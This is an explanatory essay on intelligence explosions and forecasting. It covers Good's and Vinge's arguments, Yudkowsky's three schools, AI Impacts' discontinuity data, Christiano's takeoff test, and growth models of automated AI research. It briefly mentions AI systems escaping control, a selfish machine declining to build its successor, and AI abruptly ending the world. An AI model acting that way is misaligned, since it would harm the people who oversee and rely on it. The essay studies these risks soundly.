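# Why an intelligence explosion could make past trends an unreliable guide to the future

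## The argument and its origins

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence improves far faster than before because AI systems are doing the research that improves them. For most of its history, the idea interested mainly mathematicians and science-fiction writers, but some of the people who build AI systems now think about it too. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as "a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress", in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less.

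That paper has twenty-two authors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on neural networks, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic. The philosopher Hilary Greaves and the economist Anton Korinek also signed. Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity and that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy. Well-placed people therefore take the possibility seriously, which is some evidence for it, though several of them work for companies with a stake in the matter.

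Chan and colleagues describe a loop, usually called recursive self-improvement. As AI systems get better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems that enlarge it further. The loop can run through hardware (more and better chips) or software (better algorithms, data and code). Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved system back to work on research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They concede in a note that a precise test for whether an explosion is under way is "tricky" and still to be worked out, so "months or less" is a rough scale.

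Such an explosion, they write, would be a qualitative shift from the rapid but largely steady progress of recent years. This matters for forecasting because the simplest way to forecast AI is to extend that steady progress. Writers have drawn two conclusions from this and often conflate them. The *trend claim* is that an intelligence explosion would make extrapolation from past trends unreliable. The *opacity claim* is that nobody could usefully foresee, by any method, what comes after one.

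Suppose a forecaster correctly works out from the record that, at the old pace, some capability is three years away. If an intelligence explosion compresses those three years of progress into three months, the capability arrives two years and nine months early. The trend claim is only that a correct reading of the record can give a badly wrong date in this way. The opacity claim is much stronger, because it rules out forecasting with economic models and scenario exercises as well as with fitted curves.

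### From von Neumann to Vinge

The expectation that machines would overtake people is about as old as the computer. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The word *singularity* entered the discussion separately, in an obituary.

In *John von Neumann*, a remembrance of his friend the mathematician, who had died the year before, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in human life. He writes that this acceleration seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in the form people know. Ulam reports this in a single sentence without quotation marks, although he used them for another of von Neumann's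 remarks just before it, so the wording may be Ulam's own. He does not mention thinking machines or propose a mechanism in that sentence.

A page later Ulam describes how von Neumann made political forecasts. Von Neumann's enormous knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation means extending a function beyond the region where it is first known. The method did well on the events leading up to the Second World War and on the war itself. Afterwards von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but it did not come. Ulam did not connect the two passages, but they are related mathematically. An essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, and analytic continuation cannot extend the function to that point. The phrase "essential singularity"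 therefore describes a point where von Neumann's own way of forecasting would fail, whether or not he intended it to.

Irving John Good, a British statistician and wartime codebreaker, supplied the mechanism. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of "the baby Newton and better". They would educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a far larger and more economical machine. He then expected an "explosive" development in science, which a note explains as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". Good was comparing this development with all earlier science, so he was already making a claim about trends.

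Good also saw ways the explosion might not happen. A selfish machine might not build a better one to replace it. He proposed to get around this by letting the machine improve itself, for example by becoming larger. There might also be a ceiling on machine intelligence, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none. His guess for the date was 1978.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the passage that Vinge and many others later quoted. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would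 therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong for his argument. His definition implies that the machine designs better than people do, but not that it can build something better than itself. It can do that only if its extra intelligence is enough to overcome any increase in the difficulty of finding the next improvement. An explosion also requires this step to repeat many times and quickly. Good gave no figure in the passage for the size of each gain or the time each round would take, and most of the later dispute about whether an explosion is possible concerns those two quantities.

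Good said little about prediction, but his remarks point towards the opacity claim. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*, he said the explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way". In his summary of the paper, he remarked that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He did not base an argument on this question. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

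Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University, turned Good's runaway into a claim about the limits of human understanding. He first used the term *technological singularity* on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he wrote a column about it for the magazine *Omni*. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the central passage in its entry for *Singularity*. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole, and the world "will pass far beyond our understanding". He gave science fiction as his example. Writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, he argued, and anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back and keep the world intelligible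 to author and readers.

The fuller statement came ten years later, at a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that become superhumanly intelligent
- large networks that "wake up" together with their users
- interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman
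- biological improvement of the human brain

Vernor Vinge argued that progress will be much faster when greater-than-human intelligence drives it, and that this progress will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He called the arrival of such intelligence a singularity because, after it, "our old models must be discarded" and reality follows different rules.

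Good had described a machine that surpasses its makers, and Vinge added that such a machine could make models based on past trends unreliable guides to the future. He thought Good had "captured the essence of the runaway" but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than people are tools of rabbits. He also differed from von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress going very fast. Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman minds was essential, and that without them the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed.

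In the essay, Vinge used a trend to predict when trends would stop being reliable. Computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades, and on that basis he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030. His reasoning is consistent, because a curve can be a fair guide until the process behind it changes. One can therefore accept that an intelligence explosion could make past trends unreliable without distrusting every trend.

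His evidence for the opacity claim is thinner. "Hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once have placed the unknowable millions of years away, but now their most diligent extrapolations reached it soon. This is an observation about novelists, who need characters a reader can follow and a plot that human beings can affect. An economist or a physicist might still be able to predict some features of a world that is useless for fiction.

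Vinge made the claim more strongly at some times than at others. A page on him at Elon University repeats his remark to the journalist Kevin Kelly that the singularity is so named because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In slides for a talk to computing professionals, Vinge (2005) said more carefully that what comes after is "intrinsically less knowable" than what followed earlier technological advances, and that nothing need become infinite. He also warned the audience against accepting any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", and recommended working out a variety of credible scenarios instead. He therefore accepted something close to the trend claim as a general rule. But working out scenarios makes no sense if the future is completely unknowable, because one scenario would then be as good as another.

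### Three schools and where they conflict

By 2007 people were using the word *singularity* for several ideas. In a short post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and its risks, distinguished three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The school of *accelerating change*, which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that people intuitively expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but that change speeds up because each advance in technology helps produce the next. In its strong form, the school holds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

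Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on human intelligence. In its strong form, it claims that the future after the creation of a superhuman mind is "absolutely unpredictable", because one would have to be at least as smart as that mind to know what it would do.

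Yudkowsky assigned Good and himself to the *intelligence explosion* school, which holds that intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the argument, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction that has gone critical, and the process produces minds orders of magnitude more powerful than human ones before it reaches physical limits.

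Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who makes a prediction about 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running trend in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, the forecaster cannot succeed, because that would require outguessing a superhuman mind. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, progress will by then run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, and the old curve will be much too slow. Kurzweil's school, which permits the prediction, and Vinge's, which rules it out, both use the word "singularity" for their subject.

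The strong claims of Vinge's school and Good's also contradict each other. Good's school predicts that the process will reach vastly superhuman intelligence before physical limits stop it, which is a fairly specific prediction about what happens after the singularity. If that future were absolutely unpredictable, as Vinge's school claims, there would be no basis for this prediction either.

The division also brings out an ambiguity in the phrase "past trends", which can mean either a straight line or an exponential curve. Under the core claim of accelerating change, extending the recent past in a straight line is unreliable, but extending the exponential curve still works. According to the trend claim, an intelligence explosion would upset even forecasts that already allow for steady exponential growth.

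### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky complained that many definitions of the singularity lack separate premises and conclusions, which leaves a reader nothing to test. The argument as Good and Vinge left it does have premises, though neither man set them out in a row:

1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
2. The feedback is strong enough to lift progress far above its earlier trend.
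3. Trends stop predicting when the process behind them changes.
4. People cannot foresee what much smarter agents will do.

The trend claim follows from premises 1 to 3. Until recently, human researchers did nearly all the work of improving AI, and companies could expand that workforce only as fast as they could hire and train people. If AI systems take over the work, and each improvement expands the workforce enough to speed up the next, progress will come from a different process than the one that produced the historical data, so a curve fitted to those data will describe the old process.

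The first two premises come from Good, and it is easy to assume that the second follows from the first. But AI systems could do all AI research without breaking the trend if new ideas became harder to find about as fast as the automated workforce grew. Chan and colleagues name four things that might limit the feedback: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and steps that take time, such as long training runs. A sceptic who expects AI to automate research completely can therefore reject premise 2 and still accept the trend-based forecast.

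Premise 3 is a general point about extrapolating from past data, and it applies only to trends whose causes have changed. For example, an explosion in AI research would directly undermine forecasts of AI capability based on past trends. It would undermine a similar forecast of steel production only later, through the new systems' effects on the steel industry, and perhaps not much.

The opacity claim also needs premise 4, which requires separate support because the first three premises do not address the limits of human understanding. An explosion might advance AI research a long way in a few months and then stall before producing minds much smarter than people. Every trend-based forecast of AI would have failed, but people could still understand what had happened and what was likely to come next. Alternatively, superhuman minds might arrive over decades on a smooth curve, in which case the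 trend would hold and premise 4 would still apply. Premise 4 also implicitly assumes that if people cannot foresee what an agent will do, they cannot foresee anything useful about the world it acts in.

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion, if one happens, to break with the steady progress of recent years, but they still spend much of their paper forecasting its effects. They argue that medical cures might come years or decades early, that defences against biological attack could lag behind the means of attack because vaccines have to be manufactured and distributed, and that a state with a modest lead in military research or operations might use an explosion to make that lead decisive. They call these effects uncertain and may be wrong about any of them, but they give reasons for their forecasts, and governments could use them to prepare.

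## What counts as a discontinuity

In forecasting, a *discontinuity* is a departure from an earlier trend large enough that forecasts based on that trend fail badly. A curve without any gap can make a forecast just as wrong, although mathematicians use the word only for a curve with a gap. How soon the forecast fails, and whether new data can correct it, depends on the kind of departure.

### Four ways to leave a trend

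Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 10 and grows by 20% a year. The top row of this table extends that trend for six years. The other rows are made-up histories that match the trend for the first year and then diverge from it.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 24.9 | 29.9 |
| One-off jump | 10 | 12 | 28.8 | 34.6 | 41.5 | 49.8 | 59.7 |
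| Lasting change of slope | 10 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 60.8 | 91.1 |
| Steadily rising growth rate | 10 | 12 | 15.6 | 21.8 | 32.8 | 52.4 | 89.1 |
| Singular growth | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | no finite value |

In the one-off jump, the score in year 2 is twice what the trend implied, and growth then resumes at 20% a year. From then on, the old forecast is too low by a factor of two, and every later milestone arrives a little under four years early. Forecasters can still use the old growth rate if they start from the new level.

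A lasting change of slope takes longer to notice. If growth rises from 20% to 50% a year and stays there, the score in year 2 is only a quarter above the forecast, which could pass for noise. By year 5 it is more than double the forecast, and the gap keeps widening. A few years of new data are enough to fit a new exponential, which then works as well as the old one did, but the damage in the meantime can still be severe. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that if AI merely made AI research run ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year without any change in the curve's fundamental shape.

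Fitting a new exponential does not help for long when the growth rate keeps rising, here by ten percentage points a year. If a forecaster in year 4 extends the latest rate of 50%, the forecast for year 5 will be about 6% too low, but the forecast for year 14 will be about a twentieth of the actual value. This is super-exponential growth, and it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. A forecaster can keep up only by extrapolating the rise in the growth rate as well.

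The growth rate has to keep rising, however. If it climbed to 50% and stayed there, the long-run result would be a change of slope. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses this distinction to define a software-driven explosion, in which progress must keep raising its own growth rate. This definition excludes a temporary spurt and growth that settles at a constant rate.

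In the last row, the score equals 60 divided by the number of years left until year 6. Growth is 20% in the first year, then 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, and at year 6 the formula has no finite value. This is singular growth, and the hyperbola in this row is the usual example, though Ord shows that some other curves also reach infinity at a finite date. He is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that real conditions typically slow such growth long before the critical date and bend it into an S-shape. A forecaster who had identified the hyperbola would therefore know that growth must stop following it before year 6, but she could not work out from the formula when or how.

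Until year 4, the singular row is lower than the row with the steadily rising growth rate, so anyone comparing the two before then would probably pick the wrong one as the more explosive. Ord proves more generally that, without strong assumptions about the underlying equation, no finite stretch of data can show whether growth is singular. He imagines a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 120% a month within a year, yet the measure would still be finite on every later date. In some economic models, including the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the conditions for sustained acceleration are exactly the conditions for reaching infinity in finite time. That equivalence follows from the model's equations, and accelerating data does not establish it.

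Only the one-off jump involves a leap. The other three departures can be smooth and still invalidate a forecast based on the old trend. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the work of the forecaster Tom Davidson, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at the scale of a millimetre but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson's model, which has no leap, predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

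People who argue over whether AI progress will be "continuous" are sometimes arguing about what the word means. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates this with ten thousand years of world output. One can call that history continuous because a single hyperbola fits it, or discontinuous because the industrial revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia. The essay settles on "continuous, but fast".

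### Counting jumps in years of progress

The research group AI Impacts studied how often technologies leap, measuring each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800 units. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) calls a discontinuity *large* if it is at least 100 years. Calling one *robust* is a subjective judgment that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it.

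The group examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to particle accelerators. It found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Most no longer count if a clear earlier trend is required, and only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

Nuclear weapons caused one discontinuity. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to improve from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which put them some 7,000 years ahead of the trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a short message 2,085 years ahead of its trend. Until then, the fastest way to get news from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week.

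AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its figures are at best a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. It found large, robust discontinuities in 12 of the 38 trends (32%). *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count of 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies and assumes, for comparison, that a third of these would pass as large and robust, which would be 8% of the technologies. These percentages cover long stretches of history, and a jump in any single year is far less likely. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, also by AI Impacts, calls the base rate "extremely low" and finds none of the arguments for expecting a large jump in AI convincing, though it treats the question as open.

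That base rate is good evidence against expecting a sudden leap in AI without a special reason. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, partly because none of the 38 trends concerns a technology that took over the research that improved it. The method also detects leaps but can miss smooth acceleration. AI Impacts (2019) explains that its researchers reassessed the trend at each new data point, and after several surprisingly fast years they might treat the faster pace as the new normal. In the singular row of the table above, the score has grown by an average of about 32% a year by year 4, so the doubling in year 5 counts as two and a half years of progress in one. That is a discontinuity of a year and a half, which is far too small for AI Impacts to record, even though the series reaches infinity one year later.

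The size of a jump also depends on which curve one takes to be the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, using the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in for ships in general. But those warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola would still have been a poor guide to the size of later ships, since about forty years seem to have passed before anyone built a larger one.

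Real cases also combine departures from trend that the table lists separately. In 1987 a new ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, or about −180°C, raised the record temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. Grace thinks the new rate of progress is more fundamental in cases like this, and that the jump is only its beginning.

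A jump in one trend can be foreseeable from another. For most of history, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by ship or aeroplane. In August 1957 the Soviet Union carried out the first successful test of an intercontinental missile, which was about 500 years ahead of the trend in crossing speeds. Grace observes that a missile without power for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. The old trend failed, as the trend claim would lead one to expect, but somebody who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could therefore have predicted that the record would jump once rockets had the range.

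### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test for the speed of AI's *takeoff*, its passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Takeoff is "slow", on his definition, if world economic output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. In a study for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo checked whether the economy had ever failed an equivalent test at slower speeds, by doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period at most four times as long. He found only two apparent failures, a doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC and another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The earlier one is less certain because the records are so sparse.

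The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, while an economy growing at 3% takes about 23 years to double. By the time the world had passed Christiano's test, forecasts from the old economic trend would already have failed badly. The test concerns whether the economy goes through an intermediate stage, which people could notice and react to, before growth becomes extreme. In Christiano's "fast" alternative, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between.

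Even the intermediate stage can be short. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human labour and its output triples every year. Suppose human output grows by 3% a year. If human output is 100 in the year AI output catches up with it, total output is 200 that year, up from about 90 four years earlier, and reaches about 400 a year later. The economy therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow. But growth is only about 6% in the first of those four years, so anyone who waited for a striking change in the economic figures would have perhaps two years to act.

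Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about whether AI's effect on growth will arrive gradually or in a sudden jump. Christiano expects that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that speeds up growth almost as much. Yudkowsky replies that something can have nearly all the technology of its successor and almost none of its effect. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10% of the impact. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will select AI systems for it. Yudkowsky accepts this difference but not the conclusion, because he thinks human evolution still shows that a small change in design can bring gains across a very wide range of abilities.

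He also objects to using world output at all. He argues that regulation and slow adoption hold the economy close to its path, so output could stay on trend until AI abruptly ended the world. His example is that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy accounted for the rest of the wait. His point about measurement doesn't depend on his expectation of catastrophe. World output responds only after new systems have spread through the economy, so normal growth would be weak evidence that AI research was still on its old path.

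### How the verdict depends on the measure

AI Impacts' own cases show that whether a technology counts as a discontinuity can depend on the choice of measure. The 1858 telegraph cable was two thousand years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship. Nuclear weapons broke the trend in power per unit of weight but did not clearly improve on earlier explosives in power per dollar.

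With AI, even people who agree on what to measure may disagree about how to put numbers on it. Ord gives the example of chess. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in the Elo rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018, and writers often describe progress in computer chess as linear based on such ratings. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength. On the usual scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten. If a program gains 50 points every year, its Elo rises linearly, but its odds against that opponent grow exponentially, by about 33% a year. Both descriptions are accurate, and Ord thinks it is unclear which is better.

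Taking logarithms can hide super-exponential growth in the same way. If a measure goes 10, 100, 10,000, 100,000,000, its growth rate rises sharply at each step, but its base-10 logarithms are 1, 2, 4 and 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. Two researchers tracking the same system could therefore disagree about whether its percentage growth was speeding up, and both be right, because one used the raw measure and the other used its logarithm.

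Singular growth does not disappear so easily. If a quantity rises past every limit by a certain date, its logarithm must do so by the same date, however slowly it climbs beforehand. Ord calls two measures *similar* if neither can grow without bound unless the other does too, and he shows that similar measures always agree on whether growth is singular. Other measures need not. His example compares the mean time between a system's failures with its reliability, the share of tasks it gets right. The singular series from the first table can stand for hours between failures, with each task taking an hour:

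| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | infinite |
| Logarithm of those hours (base 10) | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 1.78 | infinite |
| Tasks done correctly | 90.0% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 98.3% | 100% |

If each task takes an hour, ten hours between failures means one failure in ten tasks, or 90% reliability, and sixty hours means one in sixty. With these numbers, reliability rises in a straight line, by one and two-thirds percentage points a year, and reaches 100% in year 6. The system then stops making mistakes, so the time between failures is infinite. Many real systems never get that far, but one that does isn't paradoxical. Whether the trend breaks depends on the measure. Extending the line for reliability gives the right forecast every year, but extending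 the early 20% growth in hours between failures gives a forecast for year 5 that is less than half the actual figure.

Ord borrows a distinction from physics. A *coordinate singularity* is an infinity that results from how something is measured, and a better choice of measure removes it. An *essential singularity* remains under every choice. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, had one singularity at the event horizon and another at the centre. Physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates could remove the one at the horizon but not the one at the centre. (This use of "essential" differs from the one in complex analysis that gives Ulam's phrase its mathematical meaning.) In Ord's example, year 6 is a coordinate singularity because the hours between failures become infinite without the system becoming infinitely capable.

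Ord applies the same reasoning to a widely used measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, that a system completes at a stated success rate. He thinks this is somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a system's time horizon became infinite, it could do the kinds of task in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they took. It might still be worse than people at learning on the job, learning from few examples or creative work, which the benchmark doesn't test. Another system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computing power.

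An infinite time horizon would therefore be a remarkable achievement, but not proof of an intelligence explosion. METR could not observe one anyway, because its longest tasks take a person about 16 hours. Time horizons can still help track AI's progress at the tasks they cover, but Ord concludes that they are probably the wrong tool for detecting singular growth. He suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation time, the time one round of the improvement loop takes, because singular growth can happen only if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

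## How self-improvement changes the rate of growth

Whether automated AI research speeds up depends on whether better AI enlarges the research workforce fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Economists have an equation for weighing these effects against each other, and several recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it. It comes from a theory of growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it as

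dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A is rising at a particular moment.

### The feedback equation

The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the pace by only about 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find it hard to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists call fishing out. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same workforce can achieve.

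Under this equation, a fixed workforce could not sustain even exponential growth, because A's growth rate would fall as A rose. Steady growth requires the workforce to keep expanding. If it expands at a constant rate, A eventually grows exponentially too, doubling λ/β times for each doubling of the workforce. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many, so E is proportional to A. The workforce could be very large from the start. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI agents in one set of research tests used about half a million tokens on up to eight hours' work. Chan and colleagues divide the first figure by the second, allow for a tenfold error either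 way, and estimate a workforce equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers. They assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones.

Replacing E with kA, where k is a constant, leaves A as the only variable on the right:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate is therefore c × A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^λ through the larger workforce and divides it by 2^β because ideas have become harder to find. This table gives an example of each possible outcome. The exponent on A, 1+λ−β, appears as p. (Ord calls this exponent r, but r means λ/β here.)

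| λ | β | r | p | Each doubling of A takes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% longer than the last | fades |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | as long as the last | stays steady |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 29% less time than the last | accelerates |

Progress continues even when it is fading. With p at 0.5, for example, A grows roughly as the square of time, so it eventually passes any given level, although its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

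If p is even slightly above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed how that date depends on p, starting A at 1 with an initial growth rate of 100% per unit of time. If the unit is a year, A becomes infinite after one year when p is 2, after ten years when p is 1.1, and after a hundred years when p is 1.01. The date moves further away as p falls toward 1, but disappears only when p reaches 1.

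Ord points out that a model in which A measures computing efficiency describes an explosion of labour, where AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He suggests treating such a model as something like a lower bound, since real systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31 and takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly how long software advances now take to halve the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability.

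| Doubling | Length (months) | Total time (months) | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 2.9 times |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 3.9 times |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 times |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 6.6 times |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 8.7 times |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

Most of the acceleration comes late: the pace takes about nine and a half months to double, but passes ten times its starting value after about 17 months, during A's ninth doubling. A year of progress at the current rate would then take about five weeks. By the end of the ninth doubling, A has grown 512-fold, while a steady doubling every 4.5 months would have produced only about 14-fold growth.

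The example makes the strong assumptions that AI does all the research from the first day, that neither computing power nor data holds it back, and that λ and β stay the same while A rises several hundredfold. Chan and colleagues also measure A by training efficiency, which gives a developer more capable systems rather than more of them. They concede that it is "potentially questionable" to treat such gains as a proportional increase in researchers. The calculation also sets the first doubling at today's pace, which makes the estimate more cautious because it leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join the few thousand people now working at the leading companies.

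The value of λ also looks high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just below 1 and progress would gradually slow. If λ were 1 and r stayed at about 1.39, β would be about 0.72, and progress would still become ten times faster, after about 23 months. Keeping r fixed is probably the fairer test. When a workforce and its output have both grown steadily, r can be estimated from how many times output doubled for each doubling of the workforce, but λ and β are much harder to estimate separately. The forecast of acceleration therefore depends mainly on whether r is above 1.

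### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of machine learning, built a similar model four decades earlier in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that computer scientists were responsible for this, and that twice as many would halve the cost in two years. Once machines could do the work of computer scientists, a steady budget would buy more artificial scientists every year, and those scientists would make the next ones cheaper.

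On these assumptions, the scientific community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive budget. Solomonoff measured the budget by how much of the human community's capacity a year's spending would buy at the starting price. He found that the community reaches infinite size after about 4.6 years if the budget would buy all of that capacity, about 11 years with a tenth of that budget, and about 21.5 years with a hundredth. Spending a hundred times less therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

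Ord retells the idea with simpler numbers. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that time. This is the feedback equation with λ = 1 and β = 0, which means ideas never get harder to find. That assumption is very generous, because real chip-making has needed more and more researchers and money to keep up its pace.

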